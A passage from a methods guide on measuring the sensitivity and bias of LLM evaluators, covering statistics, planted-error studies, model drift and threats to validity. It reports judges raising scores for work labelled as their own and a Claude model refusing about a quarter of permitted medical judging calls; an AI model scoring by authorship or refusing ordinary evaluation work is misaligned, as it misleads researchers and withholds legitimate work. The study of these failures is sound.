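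The oracle shows that the three features can detect a response when there is one. It is less useful for judging how large a real reviewer's response would have to be for them to detect it. After neutral edits, the oracle's reviews kept nearly all their statements, with an average overlap of 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the ten real systems that Dycke and Gurevych checked, the overlap was between 0.27 and 0.57. Because z divides by the variation after neutral edits, a real reviewer that added the same comment and deducted the same number of points as the oracle would get a much lower z.

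A confidence interval for β1 would show which average responses the data exclude. Given the rough standard error above, it would extend about 0.13 standard deviations either side of the estimate, so the study rules out a large average response. But the study would probably miss a reviewer that lowered its score by one standard deviation for one broken paper in ten and didn't respond to the problems in the other nine, because that reviewer's average response would be only 0.1 standard deviations.

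A researcher who wants to claim that an evaluator does not respond needs an equivalence test. Before seeing the scores, the researcher chooses the smallest change in score that would matter. If the whole 90% confidence interval lies closer to zero than that change, the test supports the claim at the usual 5% level. The invented results below are for a ten-point scale where the smallest change that matters is half a point.

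| Estimated effect | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.3 to 0.1 | Any response is too small to matter |
| −0.1 | −0.9 to 0.7 | The data can't settle the question |
| −0.3 | −0.4 to −0.2 | The evaluator responds, but too weakly to matter |

The first two results are both "not significant" under an ordinary significance test, but only the first is evidence that the evaluator fails to respond.

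A reviewer may also have missed a flaw because it never received the passage containing it. Dycke and Gurevych removed all appendices and cut the end off papers that were too long for a model to handle well. They suspect the cuts hurt Phi-4 when reviewing guidelines took up part of its limited context window. If the passage was missing, the result still describes the whole reviewing system accurately but is weak evidence about the model's reasoning.

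### Correcting for many tests

Twelve systems and three features make 36 tests. If no system responded and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%. Two p-values were below 0.05, which is about as many as chance would produce. Both were for the share of positive statements, with p = 0.011 for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and p = 0.035 for Phi-4.

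Dycke and Gurevych used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among a study's significant results. It sorts *m* p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the *k*-th smallest by *m*/*k*. If a later p-value has a smaller result after multiplication, the earlier one takes that result. They corrected each feature separately, with 13 p-values per feature including the oracle's. The oracle had the smallest p-value and the DeepSeek model had the second smallest, 0.011, which became about 0.011 × 13/2 = 0.07.

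Including the oracle made the correction more lenient. Without it, the same raw p-value of 0.011 would have ranked first of twelve and been corrected to 0.13. Neither corrected value is significant, but a raw p-value of 0.007 would have been significant after correction only with the oracle included. A positive control that is certain to succeed should therefore be left out of the correction.

When even one false claim would be a serious problem, researchers can control the chance of making any. The simplest way is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. It is needlessly strict when the tests share items, as they do in a blocked design. Arawjo (2026) simulated small evaluations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* and recommends two less strict methods, Shaffer's procedure and, with at least 30 items, the Romano-Wolf procedure.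 Researchers can also reduce the need for correction by naming one main outcome and one main comparison before they collect any scores.

### Reviewers from 2026

Dycke and Gurevych ran their LLM reviewers between May and July 2025. The newest general-purpose model they tested was GPT-4.1, and Reviewer2 was built on Llama 2, which was released in 2023. Later studies have tested much stronger models.

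The closest retest uses 115 papers from the same dataset, each with one broken link. Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, counted how often a review listed the planted error among the paper's weaknesses. Three reviewing methods that ran on Qwen3.5-397B, a large model from 2026, listed it for 15% to 21% of the papers. The researchers' system, a small model trained to keep a log of claims and open questions as it reads, listed it for 27%.

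These figures are consistent with the earlier null result. A reviewer that names one error in five, and deducts a little for each, can leave the average score almost unchanged. Counting named errors is a more sensitive test because it ignores the other differences between two reviews.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers. The errors were in the mathematics, numbers, citations or general argument, and ranged from subtle to blatant. The table gives the share of errors each model detected with a one-sentence request for a review and with long, detailed instructions.

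| Model | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, detailed | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

For most of the twelve systems in the study, less than 10% of their criticisms of unaltered papers were clearly wrong, so they did not reach their detection rates by criticising everything. But many of the errors were easier to locate than a conclusion that its evidence no longer supports. The category closest to that kind of error, general issues, includes both contradictions between the abstract and the body and typing errors. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 caught 72.7% of general issues in astrophysics and 84.4% in machine learning.

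Zubeldia and colleagues treated the paper as the unit of analysis. They calculated their confidence intervals by bootstrapping, repeatedly drawing new samples of whole papers instead of single errors from the data. The paper is the right unit, but they had only 15 per field, and Arawjo found in simulations that most bootstrap intervals are too narrow with fewer than 100 items.

Omissions may be harder to notice than false statements. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and individual AI systems caught between 30 and 71 of them. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions of information. An evaluator that reliably spots a false figure in an essay may therefore not notice when a figure has been removed.

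The 2025 null result is thus a poor guide to how well the best reviewers of late 2026 can detect localized errors. The evidence of improvement is weaker for broken research logic. The only retest on the original dataset found low detection rates and did not include GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

### Choosing what to measure

The contrast between average scores and named errors shows how much the choice of outcome can matter. Studies of evaluators mostly use four.

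| Outcome | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | How often a decision changes | Shifts that cross no boundary |
| Mean score | The size and direction of the average response | Rises and falls that cancel out |
| Shift in probability | Small movements behind an unchanged verdict | Changes in reasoning that the model writes before its verdict |
| Content of the explanation | Whether the evaluator mentions the changed feature | Whether the comment affected the score |

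Suppose an evaluator answers yes or no when asked whether an essay supports its claims. It gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 for the original and 0.70 for the version without evidence. At temperature zero it answers "yes" both times, so the flip rate shows no response, but the log-odds of "yes" fall from 2.20 to 0.85.

Miller recommends using these probabilities where possible, because they remove the noise of sampling a single answer. If they aren't available, Miller advises averaging several answers, and warns against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. At temperature zero, a 0.90 and a 0.70 probability of "yes" both produce the answer "yes", so the researcher can't see the difference they wanted to measure.

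Verdict probabilities suit evaluators that give their verdict immediately. If an evaluator writes its reasoning first, the probability of the verdict depends on the reasoning in that call, so the researcher still has to average over calls.

A person or model has to interpret explanations before they can be used as data, and that interpretation has its own errors. Zubeldia and colleagues had three models from different companies decide whether a review had found each planted error, and the three agreed in 93.5% of cases. A person checked the matching for only one paper. Explanations can also leave out what the evaluator noticed. Fang and colleagues found cases in which their system logged an error but didn't mention it in the review.

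The flip rate is the natural main outcome for a claim that an evaluator is safe to use for pass-or-fail decisions, with flips from pass to fail and from fail to pass counted separately. The mean score or the shift in probability can reveal much smaller effects, which makes them useful for testing whether the evaluator responds at all.

### When an evaluator hides a real difference

An evaluator that responds too weakly also distorts any study that uses it as a measuring instrument. Arawjo demonstrates this with evalstats, a free software package for analysing LLM scores. In the example, a student building an interview coach adds rules that make its written feedback plainer. An LLM judge scores the feedback out of 25 for 60 practice sessions, with and without the rules. The data are simulated, with the true improvement from the rules set at 1.5 points.

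The estimated difference in the judge's scores is −0.08 points, with a 95% interval from −1.15 to 0.98. The judge's scores rise with quality but also with length, and the plainer feedback is shorter, so the two effects nearly cancel. Checking agreement with human scores would not reveal this problem, because the intraclass correlation is high at 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement. Across 60 simulated samples, the average gain in the judge's scores was 0.24 points, about a sixth of the true gain.

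The package corrects the estimate with a method called prediction-powered inference, which needs human scores for a random sample of the items. In its simplest form,

```
corrected difference = judge's difference on all items
                     + (human difference − judge's difference) on the sample
```

With human scores for 15 sessions in each condition, evalstats put the gain at 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. (It uses a refined version that gives the judge less weight when its scores are less informative.)

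The term in brackets is the difference between people's response to a change and the evaluator's. Suppose removing the evidence lowers an evaluator's scores by 4 points on average across 60 essays. On a random 15 of those essays, it lowers teachers' scores by an average of 10 points and the evaluator's by 5. The corrected effect is −4 + (−10 + 5) = −9. The term in brackets is −5 because the teachers' scores fell by 5 points more than the evaluator's on the same essays.

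The correction depends on sampling essays at random and having teachers score both versions of each one. Arawjo sets a minimum of 15 human scores per condition and recommends at least 30. If the teachers' scores are unreliable, the corrected estimate will be too.

Bias can also create a difference where there is none. In another of Arawjo's examples, which uses real data, six LLMs scored 860 student essays on four topics. Their average scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), while scores from trained raters did not (p = 0.47). The models had overrated one topic by 0.15 points and underrated another by 0.06 on a five-point scale. After correction with 30 human-scored essays per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Scoring more essays with the LLMs would only have made the false finding look more certain, because a larger sample reduces random error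 but not bias.

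## Threats to validity and how to check for them

A threat to validity is a specific way in which a conclusion could be wrong. A confidence interval accounts for chance, but not for threats such as a provider replacing the model halfway through a study or an evaluator refusing to score some essays. The table lists the threats that matter most with LLM evaluators, using the example of a researcher who removes the evidence from essays.

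| Threat | False result | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | A difference between two batches of essays looks like an effect of the edit | The batches differ at the pretest or come from different sources | Give every essay every edit, or assign edits at random |
| History and instrumentation | A new model version or a different prompt looks like an effect of the edit | Unedited essays also get new scores | Shuffle the calls within one day and keep everything but the essay fixed |
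| Testing and memory | The evaluator scores what it remembers, so the edit seems to have no effect | Famous essays respond less than new ones | Use unpublished essays and separate calls |
| Lost or refused outputs | The essays that still have scores respond unusually weakly or strongly | More scores are missing in one condition | Report the losses and the most they could change |
| Interference | An essay's score depends on the essays beside it | The score changes when its neighbours change | Send one essay per call |
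| One edit for a broad construct | A reaction to one kind of damage passes for a response to quality | Other edits to the same quality get other responses | Use several edits and several prompts |
| Limited generality | A habit of a few related models passes for a fact about LLMs | Results differ between developers or sets of essays | Vary both, and report each evaluator separately |

### Selection

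Kampenes, Dybå and colleagues (2009), in *A Systematic Review of Quasi-Experiments in Software Engineering*, examined 113 experiments published between 1993 and 2002. They classed 35% as quasi-experiments, though only 10% of the articles reporting these used the term. Half of the quasi-experiments had a pretest that could show whether the groups differed at the start, and only 8% mentioned selection bias as a threat. On average, the randomized experiments found larger effects. Kampenes and colleagues suggest selection bias may explain this, which would mean it can hide effects as well as create them.

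Research on whether LLM evaluators favour their own answers has the same problem, because a model's own answers and other models' answers are not randomly assigned groups. If the model rates its own answers higher, it may be biased, or its answers may be better.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found a way to separate the two explanations. They gave ten models a list of 200 one-sentence story elements, such as events, characters and settings. Each model made 30 selections of the 20 elements it judged most useful for a story. Nobody wrote the stories, so no evaluator could recognise its own prose. Each model then scored all 300 selections three times on four seven-point scales, without knowing which model had made them. For five of the ten models, the average score for their own selections differed significantly from the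 average for other models' selections.

| Evaluator | Own selections | Others' selections | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.88 | 3.79 | +1.09 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.78 | 4.92 | +0.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.01 | 3.50 | +0.51 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3.68 | 4.35 | −0.67 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 3.75 | 4.65 | −0.90 |

Kimi seems to favour itself by more than a point, but nearly every other evaluator also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. Comparing Kimi's scores with another evaluator's scores for the same selections would hold quality constant, but the difference would also reflect how severely each evaluator scores. Mistral Large 3 gave other models' selections an average score of 6.02, while Claude Opus 4.7 gave an average of 3.50.

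Chae and colleagues therefore fitted a model with a term for each influence:

```
score = overall level + evaluator's severity + selecting model's quality
        + quality of this selection + b × (1 if own, 0 if not) + error
```

Here *b* is the preference that remains after allowing for quality and severity. It was 0.18 points with all ten evaluators and 0.003 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06) after the researchers excluded Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. On every scale, those two had put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring values.

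Two evaluators that score their own and other selections almost equally (differences of +0.04 and −0.08) can still produce an apparent preference, because the equation assumes that all evaluators separate good selections from bad ones equally sharply. Suppose a model's selections are worth one point less than average, and the model gives everything a 6 when it evaluates. The equation predicts a 5 for its own selections and counts the extra point as favouritism.

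The near-zero result describes the average evaluator. When the researchers kept all ten evaluators and let *b* differ between them, the average was again not significant, but *b* had a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points across evaluators, depending on the scale. Some evaluators may well favour or penalise their own selections.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied what they told each evaluator about who had made a selection. For each evaluator, they found 40 pairs of selections that it had scored almost equally, one its own and one another model's. The evaluator then scored every selection twice, once labeled as its own and once labeled as another language model's, so half the labels were false.

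| True source | Label: own | Label: another model |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Changing the label moved the average score by more than 0.4 points, while changing the true source moved it by 0.01 or 0.02. Quality and severity can't explain the label's effect, because the same evaluator scored the same selection under both labels. All ten evaluators gave higher scores under the "own" label.

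The paper also concludes that most evaluators both raise scores for their own work and lower them for others' work. The evidence for this is weaker because it relies on comparing labelled scores with unlabelled ones from the first experiment. That experiment used a different prompt and had already been used to select the pairs. Llama 4 Maverick's scores dropped with either label, which suggests that adding any label can shift scores. A neutral label would have tested this.

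In a smaller replication with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 on a ten-point scale and novelty scores by 0.24, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. Researchers comparing evaluators' scores for different models' work should hide which model produced each item and have every evaluator score every item.

### Hosted models that change

In a classroom study, history means outside events, such as the fall of France, and instrumentation means a change in how researchers measure. With a hosted LLM, the outside event usually happens to the instrument itself. (An evaluator that can search the web is also open to ordinary history. It may find new traffic figures for the town between the pretest and the posttest.)

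A small change in output style can cause a large change in results when a parser processes the output. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites a well-known early case in which the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as written fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, with no version change visible to users. Much of the drop came from formatting marks that the later model added around its code.

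*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that degraded Claude's answers in 2025. They went unnoticed for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Also in 2025, xAI's Grok ran on the social network X with altered standing instructions on three occasions, because of rogue employees or a bad update. Checking the model's name and version number would not have exposed the Claude faults, which affected only some calls.

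Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured how often hosted models change. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer a model. They asked for one token in reply, along with the probabilities of the most likely candidates. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so they compared the averages over two sets of calls. They then shuffled the calls between the sets many times to estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference as large.

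The study found 37 likely changes on 29 endpoints. Among the providers with the most changes, the rate ranged from 0.8 a year per endpoint at Chutes to 2.2 at Fireworks. If a model changes once a year on average, the chance that it changes between two tests is about 8% when the tests are a month apart and 0.3% when they are on the same day. These rates may not apply to all providers, because the method only works on endpoints that return probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints on the gateway OpenRouter did.

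Running such a check every hour would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. For endpoints that return only text, the 2026 study uses prompts on which two possible first words are almost tied. At the lowest temperature, the model sometimes answers with one word and sometimes with the other. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that one word dominates. The researchers found these prompts by sending random inputs three times each and keeping those that produced more than one answer.

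Both methods can detect changes too small to affect any essay's score. In tests on small models, the probability method could detect a single step of further training. An alarm is therefore a reason to rescore some unedited essays and check whether their scores have changed, and by how much.

Sometimes the researcher's own software changes which model is tested. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) called Claude models both directly and through an agent harness, a program that manages a model's tasks and tools. The harness mapped the short names "Sonnet" and "Opus" to a later generation than the one they had tested directly, so they left those models out of the comparison. Saving the model name that the provider returns with each call reveals such a mix-up.

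### The same answer with and without its history

The instrument can also change while the model stays the same, if the evaluator sees different material in different conditions. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) studies this in systems where several AI agents discuss a question before one of them gives a final answer. An evaluator that reads the discussion may react to it as well as to the answer.

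In one experiment, an agent answered a question in one to three sentences and then answered it again. In the no-peer control, the prompt repeated the question, so any change came from answering twice. In another condition, the prompt added possible answers as plain text. In the main condition, the agent read what six named people thought, and they were all correct, all wrong in the same way, or evenly split. The experiment tested four small models from 2024 on 500 questions from each of three benchmarks.

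A classifier separate from the LLM evaluators estimated how strongly each final answer supported the chosen wrong claim. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, average support was 14.2% in the no-peer control, 9.0% after correct peers and 32.6% after wrong peers. The peers therefore did change the answers, and wrong peers changed them most.

Evaluators rated each of these final answers twice on a five-point scale. In the blind condition they saw only the question and the answer, and in the informed condition they also saw what the peers had said. To see why this matters, suppose the no-peer answer gets 4.0 and the answer written after peers gave wrong answers gets 3.2, both in the blind condition. In the informed condition, evaluator A gives the second answer 2.8 and evaluator B gives it 3.6.

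```
apparent effect  =  change in the answer  +  evaluator's reaction

A:  2.8 − 4.0    =  (3.2 − 4.0)  +  (2.8 − 3.2)  =  −0.8 − 0.4  =  −1.2
B:  3.6 − 4.0    =  (3.2 − 4.0)  +  (3.6 − 3.2)  =  −0.8 + 0.4  =  −0.4
```

A's and B's blind ratings agree, but a researcher who had only informed ratings would conclude that the peers did three times as much harm if they used A's ratings instead of B's.

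Real evaluators differed in this way. Guerra and colleagues estimated a coefficient for each evaluator, which is positive if seeing the peers raises ratings when the peers are right and lowers them when they are wrong. On TruthfulQA, it was +0.637 for Mistral 7B, so that model's informed ratings exaggerate the peers' effect. It was negative for Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 mini, so their informed ratings understate the effect. For Qwen2.5 7B it was almost zero (−0.008). On the other two benchmarks, which only the four open models rated, the coefficient stayed positive for Mistral and negative for Gemma and Llama, but became positive for Qwen. Averaging over such a panel could cancel out these reactions and make the evaluators look neutral.

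The coefficient doesn't show that an evaluator follows or resists the peers, because it doesn't account for whether the answer agreed with theirs. An agent may keep its correct answer after reading six wrong ones, and that answer may look better beside them.

The study then checked whether the ratings measured correctness. The four open models rated answers that the benchmarks list as right or wrong. They gave a 4 or a 5 to 73.3% of right answers when the prompt omitted the correct answer, and to 97.5% when the prompt included it. Including it also increased the average gap between the ratings of right and wrong answers from 1.59 to 3.30 points.

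The statistical model behind the coefficients had passed its usual technical checks, but those checks show only that the calculation settled on stable estimates, not that the ratings mean what the researcher thinks. The study's scale has a related weakness. Guerra and colleagues set its two ends using ratings made with the correct answer in view, but the evaluators had rated the experiment's answers without seeing it, which is much harder.

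Most of these models are old and small, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best evaluators of late 2026. The design still applies whenever an evaluator sees more than the item it is judging, such as an essay's earlier drafts or a teacher's comments. Rating the same text with and without the extra material shows how much of a change in score comes from the text.

### Testing and memory

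Separate calls prevent most carryover from the pretest, but they don't remove what the evaluator learned in training. If an essay and its grade are on the web, the evaluator may have learned both. It may then give the familiar grade even after a researcher removes evidence from the essay, and the researcher will conclude that the evaluator ignores evidence.

Researchers can test for this by comparing famous items with new ones of the same kind. In the Java study, seven of nine models gave *Month* the same score after all its documentation was removed. A researcher could write a new class with a similar purpose, length and share of comments, then remove its comments. If the scores fell, recognition would probably explain the unchanged scores for *Month*. If they stayed the same, the scores probably don't depend on the comments.

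An agent can also change its answers just because it is asked again. The no-peer control accounts for this. Similarly, a study in which models revise their essays after criticism needs a control group that revises without criticism.

### Lost and refused outputs

Attrition is the loss of participants during a study. Studies of LLM evaluators lose scores instead, when a model refuses to judge an item or gives an unreadable answer. *JudgeSense* had 25 models judge 880 items under two wordings of the same instruction. On one task, choosing the passage that better answered a question about COVID-19, a Claude Sonnet model refused 24.7% of the calls and gave unreadable answers to another 22.4%. A Claude Opus model refused 5.1%, and the other 23 models refused none.

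Bellibatlu and colleagues record refusals and unreadable answers separately. A program that combines them would report that Sonnet has trouble with the answer format and miss that it also declined to judge a quarter of the medical questions. Providers mark refusals in different ways, so a program that checks for only one provider's refusal code will report no refusals for the others.

Dropping refused items can bias the result even when both versions began with the same essays, because the edit may cause the refusals. Suppose an evaluator gives a pass or a fail to 100 original essays but refuses 20 of the edited ones. Its verdict changes on 8 of the other 80, a flip rate of 10%. The true rate for all 100 essays could be anywhere from 8%, if none of the 20 missing verdicts would have changed, to 28%, if all of them would have. Reporting that range avoids claiming more than the data support.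 If the evaluator refuses many more edited essays than originals, it is also responding to the edit through its refusals.

### Items judged together

Interference occurs when what happens to one item affects the score of another. It is a risk whenever one prompt contains several essays. If an original and its edited version appear side by side, the evaluator may exaggerate the difference between them. If all fifty essays in a prompt have had their evidence removed, the evaluator may grade them relative to one another, and the average score may hardly fall.

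The harness test in *JudgeSense* gives some idea of the risk. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the same items through direct calls and through the harness, which sent them in batches of fifty. The table shows how often it gave the same verdict when it received an identical prompt again.

| Task | Direct calls | Harness, batches of fifty |
|---|---|---|
| Is the statement correct? | 100.0% | 91.0% |
| How coherent is the summary (1 to 5)? | 99.8% | 68.4% |
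| Which passage is more relevant? | 99.0% | 82.9% |
| Which answer is better? | 96.5% | 88.1% |

Batching may not be the cause, because the harness also hid the temperature setting and may have added its own instructions. To isolate the effect of batching, a researcher would send the same items through one system, both alone and in batches, and vary the other items in each batch.

Batches can also come back incomplete, as one did with eight answers missing. If the program had matched the remaining answers to items by position, every item after the first missing answer could have received another item's verdict. The researchers rejected the batch and ran it again.

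### One edit, one wording

Letting one version of a treatment stand for a whole construct is an error that Shadish and colleagues call mono-operation bias. There are other ways to make code less readable than replacing names with vegetables, and other ways to weaken an essay than deleting the traffic counts. An evaluator may notice vegetable names in a Java class but miss a misleading name that looks plausible. In the study of overstated claims, turning "some" into "all" changed verdicts about twice as often as removing a hedge did, so a researcher who tried only one of these edits could have reported double or half the sensitivity that the other would have shown. Testing several edits reduces this risk and also helps with compound treatments, because different edits are less likely to have the same side effects.

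Using only one wording of the instruction is another threat to validity. In *JudgeSense*, when models rated summaries from 1 to 5, rewording the instruction reduced agreement by 18.1 percentage points more than repeating it did. When models judged whether a statement was correct, the extra loss was 5.7 points. Much of this difference came from the number of options, since merging the five ratings into high and low reduced the extra loss for summaries to 7.4 points. If a study measures an evaluator's response to an edit with only one prompt, the result may therefore partly reflect how that prompt is worded.

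A faulty instruction can produce what looks like a finding, as happened in an earlier version of the benchmark. Some prompts asked whether a text was accurate, and one asked whether it contained errors, so "no" meant opposite things and a model that answered both correctly counted as inconsistent. Nearly every model had the same flip rate, which pointed to the problem. When very different models produce almost identical figures, the test is often the cause. This was also true in the Java study, where a constant answer would have reached the same agreement figures.

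### A few evaluators standing for all

Bellibatlu and colleagues first tested only three models, all from one company, and concluded that the type of task matters more to stability than the choice of evaluator. They withdrew that conclusion after the full study, which tested 25 models from eight developers. The three original models had been similar because they were related. In the full study, the loss from rewording for ratings of summaries ranged from 6.2 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 33.2 for a small Llama model.

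Treating related models as independent also makes averages look too certain. Bellibatlu and colleagues had decided that a loss of less than two points didn't matter in practice. The average loss was reliably above that limit on all four tasks when they treated every model as independent, but on only two when they grouped models by developer. Even this larger study included no OpenAI models and used only English texts.

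A small sample widens the confidence interval, but the interval doesn't show whether a study left out a developer, a language or a kind of essay.

### The Java study's own list

*Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* has a section that groups the study's threats under the four kinds of validity. Simões and Venson were more open about such threats than most researchers in Kampenes's review.

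| Threat they name | Their remedy | How well it works |
|---|---|---|
| The provider changes the model | All calls to a model within a short time on one day | Well |
| They chose the classes themselves | A pretest with every model and both tools | Partly |
| Scores vary between runs | Ten scores for each version, with statistical tests | Well for each file, but there are only twelve files |
| Readability is hard to define | A literature review and an established classifier | Partly, since the classifier hardly reacts to bad names |
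| One stereotyped edit per attribute, made by the researchers | The same literature review and classifier | Hardly at all |
| Manual edits may be inconsistent | Simple rules for each edit | Well |

Making all the calls on the same day removes most of the risk that a model is updated between them, and the rates that Chauvin and colleagues measured suggest how much. Some risk may remain, since two models scored an unchanged file differently from one batch to the next. Shuffling the order of the versions within the day would have added protection without requiring more calls.

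The pretest addresses only one part of selection bias. It records where each class started, so each class is compared with itself and differences between classes can't be mistaken for an effect of the renaming. But the twelve files were hand-picked, and the pretest can't show that they represent Java code in general or that other files would respond the same way. The pretest showed that all twelve classes began in the classifier's readable range, which was a reason to add less readable ones before starting the edits.

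Simões and Venson could have addressed the threat from a single type of edit by adding a second type, such as abbreviated or misleading names, or by using edits from programmers outside the team. Wang and Barr later used several kinds of bad names and found the same strong response. Simões and Venson's comparison tools hardly reacted to the renaming, so they can't guarantee that the edits changed readability, although Simões and Venson write that they do.

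The list leaves out two threats to the result for comments, namely the models' possible familiarity with *Month* and the shorter files.

### A checklist for readers

- **Comparison.** Did the researchers compare the edit with a repeated original and with a neutral edit of the same size and type?
- **Groups.** Did every evaluator score every version of every item? If not, did chance decide which items received the edit?
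- **Stability.** Does the study give the exact model version and the dates and order of the calls? Did unedited items keep their scores?
- **Context.** Apart from the item, did the evaluator see the same thing in every condition, with no clue to who wrote it?
- **Memory.** Could the evaluator have met the items in its training data or earlier in the conversation?
- **Losses.** How many outputs were refused or unreadable in each condition, and could they reverse the result?
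- **Separation.** Did each call contain only one item, or one pair if the task was to compare?
- **Construct.** Did the researchers use more than one edit and more than one prompt, and did people confirm what the edits changed?
- **Known cases.** Did the evaluator separate items of known good and bad quality under the same prompt?
- **Reach.** How many developers and sources of items does the study cover, and does it report each evaluator separately?
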